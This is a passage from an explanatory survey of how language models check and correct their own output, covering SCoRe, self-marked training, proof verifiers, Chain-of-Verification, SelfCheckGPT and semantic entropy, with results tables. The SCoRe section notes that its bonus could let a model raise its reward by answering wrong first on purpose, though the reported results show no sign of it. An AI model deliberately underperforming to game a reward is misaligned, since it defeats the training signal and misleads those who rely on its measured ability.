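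The other reason was *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as correcting a mistake. In the fifth row of the table, the model neither fixed nor broke any answers. Training on the model's own fresh attempts removes the distribution shift, but Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts still led to collapse.

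### How SCoRe rewards an improvement

SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't raise its score by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to improve on what it wrote.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for improving between them.

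If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, a model that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and one that spoils a right answer loses 2. Leaving the answer as it was, whether right or wrong, earns no bonus.

If the rewards for both attempts are added, a bonus this large makes the total reward higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers. A model could in principle increase its reward by getting its first attempt wrong. The MATH results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

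In one successful correction, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. This reduced the product to 24, and the model correctly answered 3.

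Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and after training it scored 4.4 points higher. Most of the improvement came from a 14.4-point drop in the share of problems that went from right to wrong. The share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points.

SCoRe's final accuracy of 64.4% should be compared with that of a version trained to maximize the accuracy of a single answer, which reached 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's two attempts gained 2.6 points over that, or 13 problems out of 500. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered the final accuracy by 3.0 points, and leaving out the bonus lowered it by 1.8. These differences are small enough that repeated training runs would be useful.

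SCoRe also outperformed voting alone with the same number of samples, a comparison that is missing for most self-correction methods. With 32 solutions per problem, an ordinary vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 first attempts and 16 corrections of them, then taking a vote, raised it by 10.5 points.

During training, a program compares every answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. The trained model gets no such feedback in use, but it can correct itself because it learned when to revise an answer from thousands of problems with known answers. Oracle labels are therefore legitimate in training as long as the test problems are new, even though using them during a test of self-correction would invalidate it. Because training depends on these checks, the method is limited to subjects with plenty of problems whose answers a program can check.

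### Training on the model's own verdicts

A model could escape that limit if it could mark its own training examples. Qi and colleagues, whose experiment with puzzles about liars and truth-tellers was described earlier, tested how much this helps. Gemma 3 4B gained less from further rounds of training on examples it had marked itself than from the first. Its accuracy rose from 40.7% after one round to 44.1% after three, or 44.8% when training started with easy puzzles and moved to harder ones. Two rounds with true labels brought it to 53.3%.

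Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 8 to 13 points. The 13-point figure overstates the difference because it compares one round of self-marked training with two rounds of true labels. When the number of rounds was equal, the gap was about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two. However, they tried several thresholds for accepting the model's verdicts, and these figures use the best one, which favours self-marking.

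Self-marked training was still useful as preparation. A round of it on easy puzzles, followed by a round with true labels on harder ones, also reached 53.3%, so using true labels in the easy round gave no improvement over using the model's own verdicts.

Model size also mattered. With feedback and revision, the 12-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as it did with training on true labels, but the 1-billion-parameter model didn't improve. When the smaller model reviewed its solutions, it frequently changed right ones to wrong ones.

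The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on its own verdicts about 20,000 varied problems, Gemma 3 4B rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems involving tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably recognize a plausible but flawed solution to an open-ended problem. They also found that training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt but hardly changed its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. This fits the account of self-improvement as sharpening, in which a model becomes more likely to give answers it could already produce.

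### Training a model to judge its own proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard for all of these methods because they have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers often declared faulty proofs valid. When their proof-writing model assessed its own proof in the same response, it also tended to call the proof correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

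Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the scores mathematicians gave to proofs: 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamental flaws. The verifier could earn full reward for the right score even if the faults it listed were not real, so they trained a second model to check those faults. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

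The proof writer then learned to assess itself. Its reward, for a response in the required format, was

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the writer gives itself and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns 0, but the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24. A complete proof earns 1 if the writer recognizes it as complete and 0.76 if the writer scores it 0. Honesty about a failure therefore pays, though much less than success.

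In the final competition tests, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones using the reported faults, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

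These results are strong evidence that a trained model can find and repair flaws in its own proofs without outside help at inference time. They don't show how much revision improved on a single attempt, because the experts did not grade single attempts at the same problems. Shao and colleagues measured revision on 31 problems considered for the 2024 IMO. Scores rose as they allowed more attempts, up to eight, but their own verifier gave the scores. They had trained the proof-writing model to score well with that verifier, so the two may miss the same errors.

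### Checking olympiad proofs by prompting alone

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did without extra training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, all reasoning models from 2025, and in each run one model did everything:

1. It writes a proof, then reviews and improves it.
2. A new prompt gives it the problem and the proof, and tells it to report every fault without fixing any. It has to distinguish errors that break the argument from steps that lack justification.
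3. It can then review the report and delete faults that aren't real.
4. It revises the proof, and the check begins again. The procedure accepts a proof only after it passes five checks.

Repeated checks guard against false acceptance, and the review of the fault report guards against false rejection. If each check independently missed a given flaw 30% of the time, the flaw would pass all five only about once in 400 cases. In practice, the same model runs every check, so the checks share many weaknesses, and Huang and Yang did not measure how often the checks fail.

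The procedure solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of the three models. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics competitions, had the same models write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best. Human graders scored the chosen proofs at 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. These much lower scores suggest that the procedure's revisions mattered.

The comparison has weaknesses. Huang and Yang published the proofs in full but named no independent grader. They also ran the procedure "some number of times" per problem, so it may have used much more computation than the 32 attempts. Part of the gain probably came from additional reasoning tokens. Gemini could use at most 32,768 per call and almost always used them all on its first draft, so each further call let it continue unfinished work.

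Better evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, so the problems were new. MathArena, which is independent of Huang and Yang, ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it at 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. Those scores would have placed third and 92nd among the 434 human participants. This comparison doesn't control for computation either.

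Two differences may explain why this gain of 37 points is so much larger than the 1.5 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues measured. First, their models were rechecking short answers that were usually right, while first drafts of olympiad proofs are usually flawed and leave far more to fix. Second, the model checks the proof in a separate call, where it sees only the problem and the finished proof and has detailed instructions to examine every step. A model that rereads its own chain of thought has its earlier reasoning in view and no instruction to look for faults.

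## Checking a text claim by claim

A model can check a biography or a list of names one fact at a time because most of the facts don't depend on each other. A proof is different because each step depends on earlier ones, so a checker has to follow it from start to finish. In *factored self-verification*, the model splits its text into claims, checks each one separately and uses the results to revise the text. This is meant to catch *hallucinated claims*, which the model presents as fact but which are false or unsupported by its source.

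Checking claims one at a time could work better than asking a model to review the whole text. A model reviewing a page has to notice which claims are doubtful as well as judge them, while a model given the question "Where was she born?" only has to answer it. The prompt for each check can also omit the draft, so the model can't copy its errors or try to justify them. In the snowballing experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could reject many of their own false claims when asked about them separately. Omitting the draft also removes the signs of authorship that can make a model rate its own text leniently.

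### The four steps of Chain-of-Verification

The best-known version is Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One model carries out every step:

1. *Draft.* The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. *Plan.* Given the question and the draft, it writes questions that test the facts in the draft. If the draft dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, the model might ask when the war started and ended.
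3. *Answer.* It answers these questions from memory, without a search engine.
4. *Revise.* It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Dhuliawala and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT names politicians born in New York City. The first three rows below come from that example, and the last two are hypothetical:

| Name in the draft | Model's answer about the birthplace | True birthplace | Result |
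|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Chicago | Chicago | Rightly removed |
| Donald Trump | Queens, New York City | Queens, New York City | Rightly kept |
| Michael Bloomberg | Boston | Boston | Rightly removed |
| Nelson Rockefeller | New York City | Bar Harbor, Maine | Wrongly kept |
| Bernie Sanders | Burlington, Vermont | Brooklyn, New York City | Wrongly removed |

The model had learned enough to reject Clinton and Bloomberg but included them in the list anyway. The false claim about Rockefeller survives because the error is in what the model learned, so the check repeats it. Sanders belongs on the list, but a wrong answer to the check removes him.

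The wording of a checking question can also affect the answer. ChatGPT correctly gave former Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida's birth date as July 29, 1957, but when asked whether he was born on July 27, it said yes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore preferred open questions, which don't suggest an answer. On one set of list questions, when the model answered each checking question separately, 22% of the names in the final lists were right with open checking questions and 19% with yes-or-no ones.

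### Hiding the draft during the check

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four ways of carrying out the check:

- *Joint.* A single prompt produces the questions and their answers, with the draft in view.
- *Two-step.* One prompt produces the questions, and another answers them all without the draft.
- *Factored.* Each question has its own prompt, without the draft or the other questions.
- *Factor and revise.* After the factored check, a further prompt for each question compares the answer with the draft and marks the original fact as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent.

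The experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023, with worked examples in the prompts. The easier list task had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and the harder one had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. MultiSpanQA had 418 questions with several short answers each, and answers were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the biographies, a separate program estimated the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, but the model didn't see the results. The name counts below were calculated from the published averages per question.

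| | Easier lists: right names | Easier lists: wrong names | Harder lists: precision | MultiSpanQA: F1 | Biographies: facts supported | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 33 | 165 | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 23 | 55 | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 21 | 38 | 21% | | | |
| Factored | 21 | 44 | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor and revise | | | | | 71.4% | 12.3 |

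Hiding the draft helped on both list tasks, where the two-step version did better than the joint version. Giving each question its own prompt made no clear further difference. The factored version, which does this, left six more wrong names than the two-step version on the easier lists but was one percentage point more precise on the harder ones.

Every version also removed correct names. On the easier lists, more than a third of the correct names were lost, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small. It is about what one would expect from their figures for the checks. Only 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. If that 70% applied equally to correct and incorrect names, the check would keep 23 of the 33 correct names and remove at least 115 of the 165 incorrect ones.

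The biographies lost less correct material. An average draft had about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts, calculated from the number of facts and the share that were supported, while the factor-and-revise version had about 8.8 and 3.5. The separate comparison step seems to help the model keep good material while removing bad. In the final prompt, the model reads that the answers came "from another source", although it wrote them itself. This wording might make it more likely to reject claims in its draft, but the experiment didn't test that.

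Shorter texts probably don't fully explain these gains. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut biographies by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, the share of supported facts rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. However, they did not compare CoVe with simply asking the model to review its draft, or with using the same number of calls to write new drafts. Their results fit the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for answers a model can break into parts and check separately, but don't show that CoVe is the best use of the extra computation.

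### Checking a summary against its source

A model that summarizes a document can check the claims in its summary against the text instead of relying on memory. George and Stuhlmüller (2023) tested this in *Factored Verification*. They count a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. For example, if a summary says that a city's transport policy was meant to be sustainable, that claim is a hallucination unless the paper gives that purpose.

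Their detector splits a summary into claims and estimates the probability *pᵢ* that the source supports each one. It treats the claims as independent, so the probability that the whole summary is correct is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

A summary fails if this product is below a threshold. (The paper has the inequality the other way round, evidently by mistake.) On 4,000 items from HaluEval, where half of the summaries contain a subtle hallucination, the accuracy was as follows:

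| | One verdict after step-by-step reasoning | Claims checked separately |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 76.2% |

The 61.2% comes from an earlier study, but George and Stuhlmüller also had ChatGPT list and check all the claims in a single prompt, which scored 63.3%. So listing the claims helped much less than checking them in separate prompts. GPT-4's 0.7-point gain is too small to be good evidence that splitting helped.

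They then applied the method to summaries that each answered a research question using the abstracts of eight papers. The questions came from 200 searches on Elicit. To save computation, they treated each sentence with a citation as a claim and showed the checker only the abstracts cited in that sentence. The model then used the criticisms of the unsupported sentences to revise the summary, with instructions to change nothing else.

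| Summaries by | Flagged claims per summary | Estimated hallucinated claims per summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.46 |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.49 |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 → 1.43 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 → 1.86 | 1.57 → 1.24 |

George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all of its "supported" verdicts but only 66% of its "unsupported" ones, so their estimates are two-thirds of the flagged counts. They applied this correction to all four models, before and after revision, although the share of false alarms could differ in each case.

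The figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are also averages over different critics and judges, and an appendix gives the separate results. These are flagged claims per summary:

| Writer | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.55 → 1.19 | 0.84 → 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 → 0.51 | not reported |

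Revision looked more successful whenever the critic was also the judge. Revising to satisfy a critic removes whatever it flagged, including false alarms, so the same model will find less to flag afterwards. Only the first and last rows are intrinsic self-correction, and only the first includes a verdict from a different judge. That judge scored ChatGPT's summaries slightly worse after revision. The evidence that these models reduced their own hallucinations is therefore weaker than the averages suggest. GPT-4's starting average of 1.26 seems to be an error, since the mean of 1.55 and 0.84 is about 1.20.

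When GPT-4 instead criticized the whole summary at once, the number of flagged claims rose from 1.55 to 2.13. But the prompt's request for "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback encourages a model to invent faults. A neutral prompt might have raised the number less, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of checking claim by claim.

The abstracts were in the original prompt, so the check gave the model no new information, only a second, closer look at what it had already read. One summary stated that a study had found shorter waiting times for certain patients, but the abstract stated only that the study investigated the question. The model can catch that mistake by rereading a single abstract, whereas to check a politician's birthplace it has to rely on memory.

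### Checking from memory

In *closed-book checking*, a model judges a claim using only what is stored in its weights. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. They asked three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to reason about single claims from nine datasets and rate their truth. The average AUROC was 0.720, where 0.5 is chance. Adding five search results raised it to 0.775, but the much larger GPT-4.1 did better without searching, at 0.840.

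These figures come from conditions that were favourable in one respect, because Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only claims that made sense by themselves. They also tested the models on claims from people and other models, so the results don't show how well a model recognizes its own errors. A model may be worse at that, because the errors it writes are likely to be claims it also judges to be true.

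Training can make closed-book checks more useful by teaching a model to withhold doubtful answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do I Really Know?* with a method called VeriFY. For each trivia question in the training data, the model gave an answer, answered a related question without seeing the first answer, and then answered the original question again. A separate judge model decided whether the two answers to the original question agreed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these records so that it would run the check itself and decline to answer if its answers conflicted. They excluded false answers from the training signal so that the model could learn from the check without learning to repeat the errors.

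On new trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 32.2% to 9.8% of all questions, and its right answers fell from 67.1% to 60.9%. Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 9.7%, and its right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. Declining to answer when several sampled answers disagreed worked almost as well for Gemma, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right, but Qwen lost more right answers that way. Altinisik and colleagues tested short factual questions, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to check a long text this way.

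Training doesn't remove the problem of false beliefs. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that CoVe without outside data may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which searches for its answers, had a smaller share of supported facts in its biographies than Llama with CoVe (61.6% against 71.4%), but did better on very rare facts. Some later versions use external feedback, replacing the answers from memory with search results, as *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) did with Bing.

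### What splitting a text can lose

A claim may mean something different outside its original sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of John Smith's view of government regulations. If the extracted claim doesn't say which regulations the sentence was about, a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject a true statement.

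But adding the context back puts several facts in the claim and leaves it unclear which one to test. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) therefore recommends adding only enough context for the claim to stand alone. *DnDScore* (2024) gives the checker both the short claim and a version with context, which changes some of the verdicts. Careful splitting can keep such problems rare. *VetScore* (2026) manually checked how 120 passages about veterinary medicine had been split and found faults in 11, most of them minor.

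Splitting a text into claims can also hide errors in how facts are connected. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries that wrongly implied a link between two independent findings. Checking the whole sentence can catch this error, but checking each finding separately will miss it because both findings are correct on their own.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because the questions come from the draft. A biography that leaves out a criminal conviction can pass every check. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats such half-truths as a separate kind of failure, in which missing context defeats a claim that the evidence seems to support. Precision scores can't detect omissions either, and a model can raise its precision by saying less. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures how many of the relevant facts a text includes.

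False rejections add up over the claims of a long text, as they do over the steps of a long solution. A checker that rejects 5% of true claims has a 76% chance of rejecting at least one in a text with 28 true claims. Scoring a text by multiplying its claims' probabilities also penalizes length. If every claim has a 98% chance of being supported, a summary with five claims scores 0.90 and one with 30 scores 0.55, so longer summaries are more likely to fall below a fixed threshold.

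It is also unclear how much splitting improves accuracy when the checker already has the evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026), which uses retrieved documents, explains that splitting might help because strong support for two parts of a claim can otherwise hide a contradiction of the third. But *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims before checking them against a document barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence, but repeating the same evidence for every part made little difference on one dataset and lowered accuracy on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions lowered accuracy, because some sub-questions led the model away from the main point.

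The computation needed grows with the number of claims. For a draft with 12 claims and one question per claim, joint CoVe takes three model calls, factored CoVe takes 15, and the factor-and-revise version takes 27. The separate checks can run at the same time, which limits the delay but not the total computation. Source-based checks must also include the relevant part of the source in every prompt. *MiniCheck* put the extra computation from splitting a text into claims at two to four times and advised against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy.

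## Comparing repeated samples to catch hallucinated claims

In a factored check, the model usually answers each question only once, and it might answer differently if asked again. If it has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, while guesses should vary. A program can ask the same question several times, sampling the answers with some randomness, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model hasn't learned the fact. The model never has to judge whether an answer is right, so a tendency to approve its own answers can't distort the result.

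*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and other times names it as KRAS G12D. The paper uses the word *confabulation* for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Repeated sampling can reveal these errors.

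### Comparing a passage with other drafts

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to whole passages. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about a person, and then 20 more from the same prompt at a higher temperature. In the most accurate version of the method, a language model reads each of the 20 samples and answers whether it supports a given sentence of the first passage. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With *N* samples, the score for sentence *i* is the average:

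*S*(*i*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_N) / *N*

If 15 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, the sentence scores 0.75. A version that needs less compute uses a small model trained to recognize when one text contradicts another. The version that needs the least compute only counts words, and flags a sentence if it contains a word that is rare in the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages containing 1,908 sentences, 73% of which people had marked as partly or wholly false. The first two columns of figures show the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a detector flags more sentences. The last column shows the correlation with people's scores for whole passages.

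| | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | |
| GPT-3's average word probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Samples, word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Samples, contradiction model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Samples, language model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia paragraph, language model | 93.6 | 73.1 | 0.86 |

Two other versions, based on text similarity and on multiple-choice questions, had mixed results against GPT-3's word probabilities. In the last row, the checker read the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. This made it only slightly better at finding false sentences, but that test was easy because most sentences were false. On the harder task of finding badly wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely made up, the checker scored 53.2 with the samples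 and 65.3 with the Wikipedia paragraph, compared with 29.7 for random guessing.

ChatGPT checked the passages in these rows, so the test was not purely intrinsic. When GPT-3 checked its own passages using four samples, the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT used the same four. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on using a second model.

### Grouping answers by meaning

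Comparing answers word by word would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by measuring *semantic entropy*, the uncertainty over the meanings of the answers rather than their wording:

1. *Sample.* The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. *Group.* A program takes each answer in turn and compares it with the first answer in every existing group. If each implies the other in the context of the question, the answer joins that group. Otherwise, it starts a new one.
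3. *Score.* The program calculates the entropy of the groups.

If P(*c*|*x*) is the probability that an answer to question *x* falls into group *c*, the semantic entropy is

SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c*|*x*) ln P(*c*|*x*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. To estimate P(*c*|*x*), the program adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the program can use the share of samples in each group instead, which works about as well.

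Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and 0.90 nats is about 1.3 bits. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when they all have different meanings. It is 0 even if the shared answer is false.

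Farquhar and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They used six models from 2023 in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | AUROC |
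|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Classifier trained on the model's activations and on labelled answers | 0.687 |

P(True) is a form of self-verification, and it was given up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts. Disagreement among the model's samples still predicted its errors better than its own judgement did. However, P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller in stronger models.

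Some of the question sets also come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues left these out to make the questions harder, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. In ordinary use, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

### When the most frequent answer is right

Self-consistency, the voting method that served earlier as a baseline for self-correction, picks the most common answer among the same samples, even if that answer falls short of a majority. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, the right one almost always wins a vote among 100 samples.

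If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 50%, the right one 40% and a third 10%, voting over more samples makes the result worse. A single answer is right 40% of the time, a vote among 100 samples about 14% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to settle a vote grows in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between the two most probable answers. A gap of 10 points therefore takes about nine times as many samples as a gap of 30.

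Semantic entropy doesn't show which of these two votes is right. It would be about 1.75 nats in the first case, where the vote is right, and 0.94 nats in the second, where the vote is wrong. The score measures how widely the answers spread, so a high value is a reason to distrust a single answer but not necessarily the winner of a vote.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured how much voting leaves unsolved, using 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to each of 500 MATH problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with little improvement after about 64 samples, although 88% of the problems had at least one right answer among the samples. The model had a better than even chance of answering correctly on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones where the right answer was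 in the minority but the wrong answers were scattered.

On hard multiple-choice questions, voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times each. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, voting lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions, but average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. These counts include very small losses, such as a drop from 5% to zero on a single question. The losses are also less surprising because both models started not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

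### Errors the model repeats

Comparing samples can't reveal an error that appears in all of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and name misconceptions in the training data and systematic reasoning failures as causes of such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

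They then tested several detectors on four models. The table gives the range of AUROC values over the models and both sets of questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

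The low figures for semantic entropy follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, so correct answers could hardly have had lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. Asking the model for a verdict did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors but worse on inconsistent ones, so the two kinds of check can complement each other.

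Agreement among samples can be a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. Bahuguna found that on the GPQA Diamond questions where samples agreed most, the most common answer was wrong 47.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.4% for Llama-3-8B. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a similar result by Ding for a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is less certain because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions also reflects an option's position rather than its content.

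Training models to reason may make repeated errors more uniform. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, taking eight answers to each problem, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical:

| | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% → 51% | 30% → 49% |
| AIME | 14% → 26% | 10% → 19% |
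| GPQA Diamond | 65% → 77% | 61% → 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% → 75% | 59% → 77% |

The probability also rose for both models on a fifth set, AMC. The increase persisted when Althoubi compared only problems where both modes had produced at least two errors, so it isn't just due to the models making their errors on different problems. Reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. But comparing samples is less likely to expose the errors that remain.

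Leading models of 2026 can also repeat the same error across samples. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly judged a 59-year-old veteran ineligible under a set of rules in all three runs, because they confused two separate exemptions. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. It would have raised a warning for GPT-5-mini, which was right in one run out of three. Models failed this scenario more often than any other, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

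### Rewording the question

Some repeated errors depend on the exact input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used school mathematics problems whose numbers can be changed and found that gpt-oss-20b, with little reasoning, repeatedly failed a simple multiplication when one fraction was 2/7. Changing the numbers could expose this mistake, which sampling the same problem again would reproduce.

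For factual questions, the equivalent is to ask for the same fact in different words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors due to missing knowledge from *semantic illusions*, where the model gets a question wrong but can answer an equivalent one correctly. ChatGPT's conflicting answers about Fumio Kishida's birthday, described earlier, are an example. Paraphrasing the question would have revealed the conflict, even if ChatGPT always gave the same answer to the same wording.

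Paraphrases can also create false alarms. "Where is she from?" and "Where was she born?" may have different correct answers, so a careless rewording makes a model look uncertain about a fact it knows. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

### Long texts and mistakes in grouping

Longer texts vary for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. If a model rewrites the second sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family in one sample and career in another. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim, averaged over the six questions.

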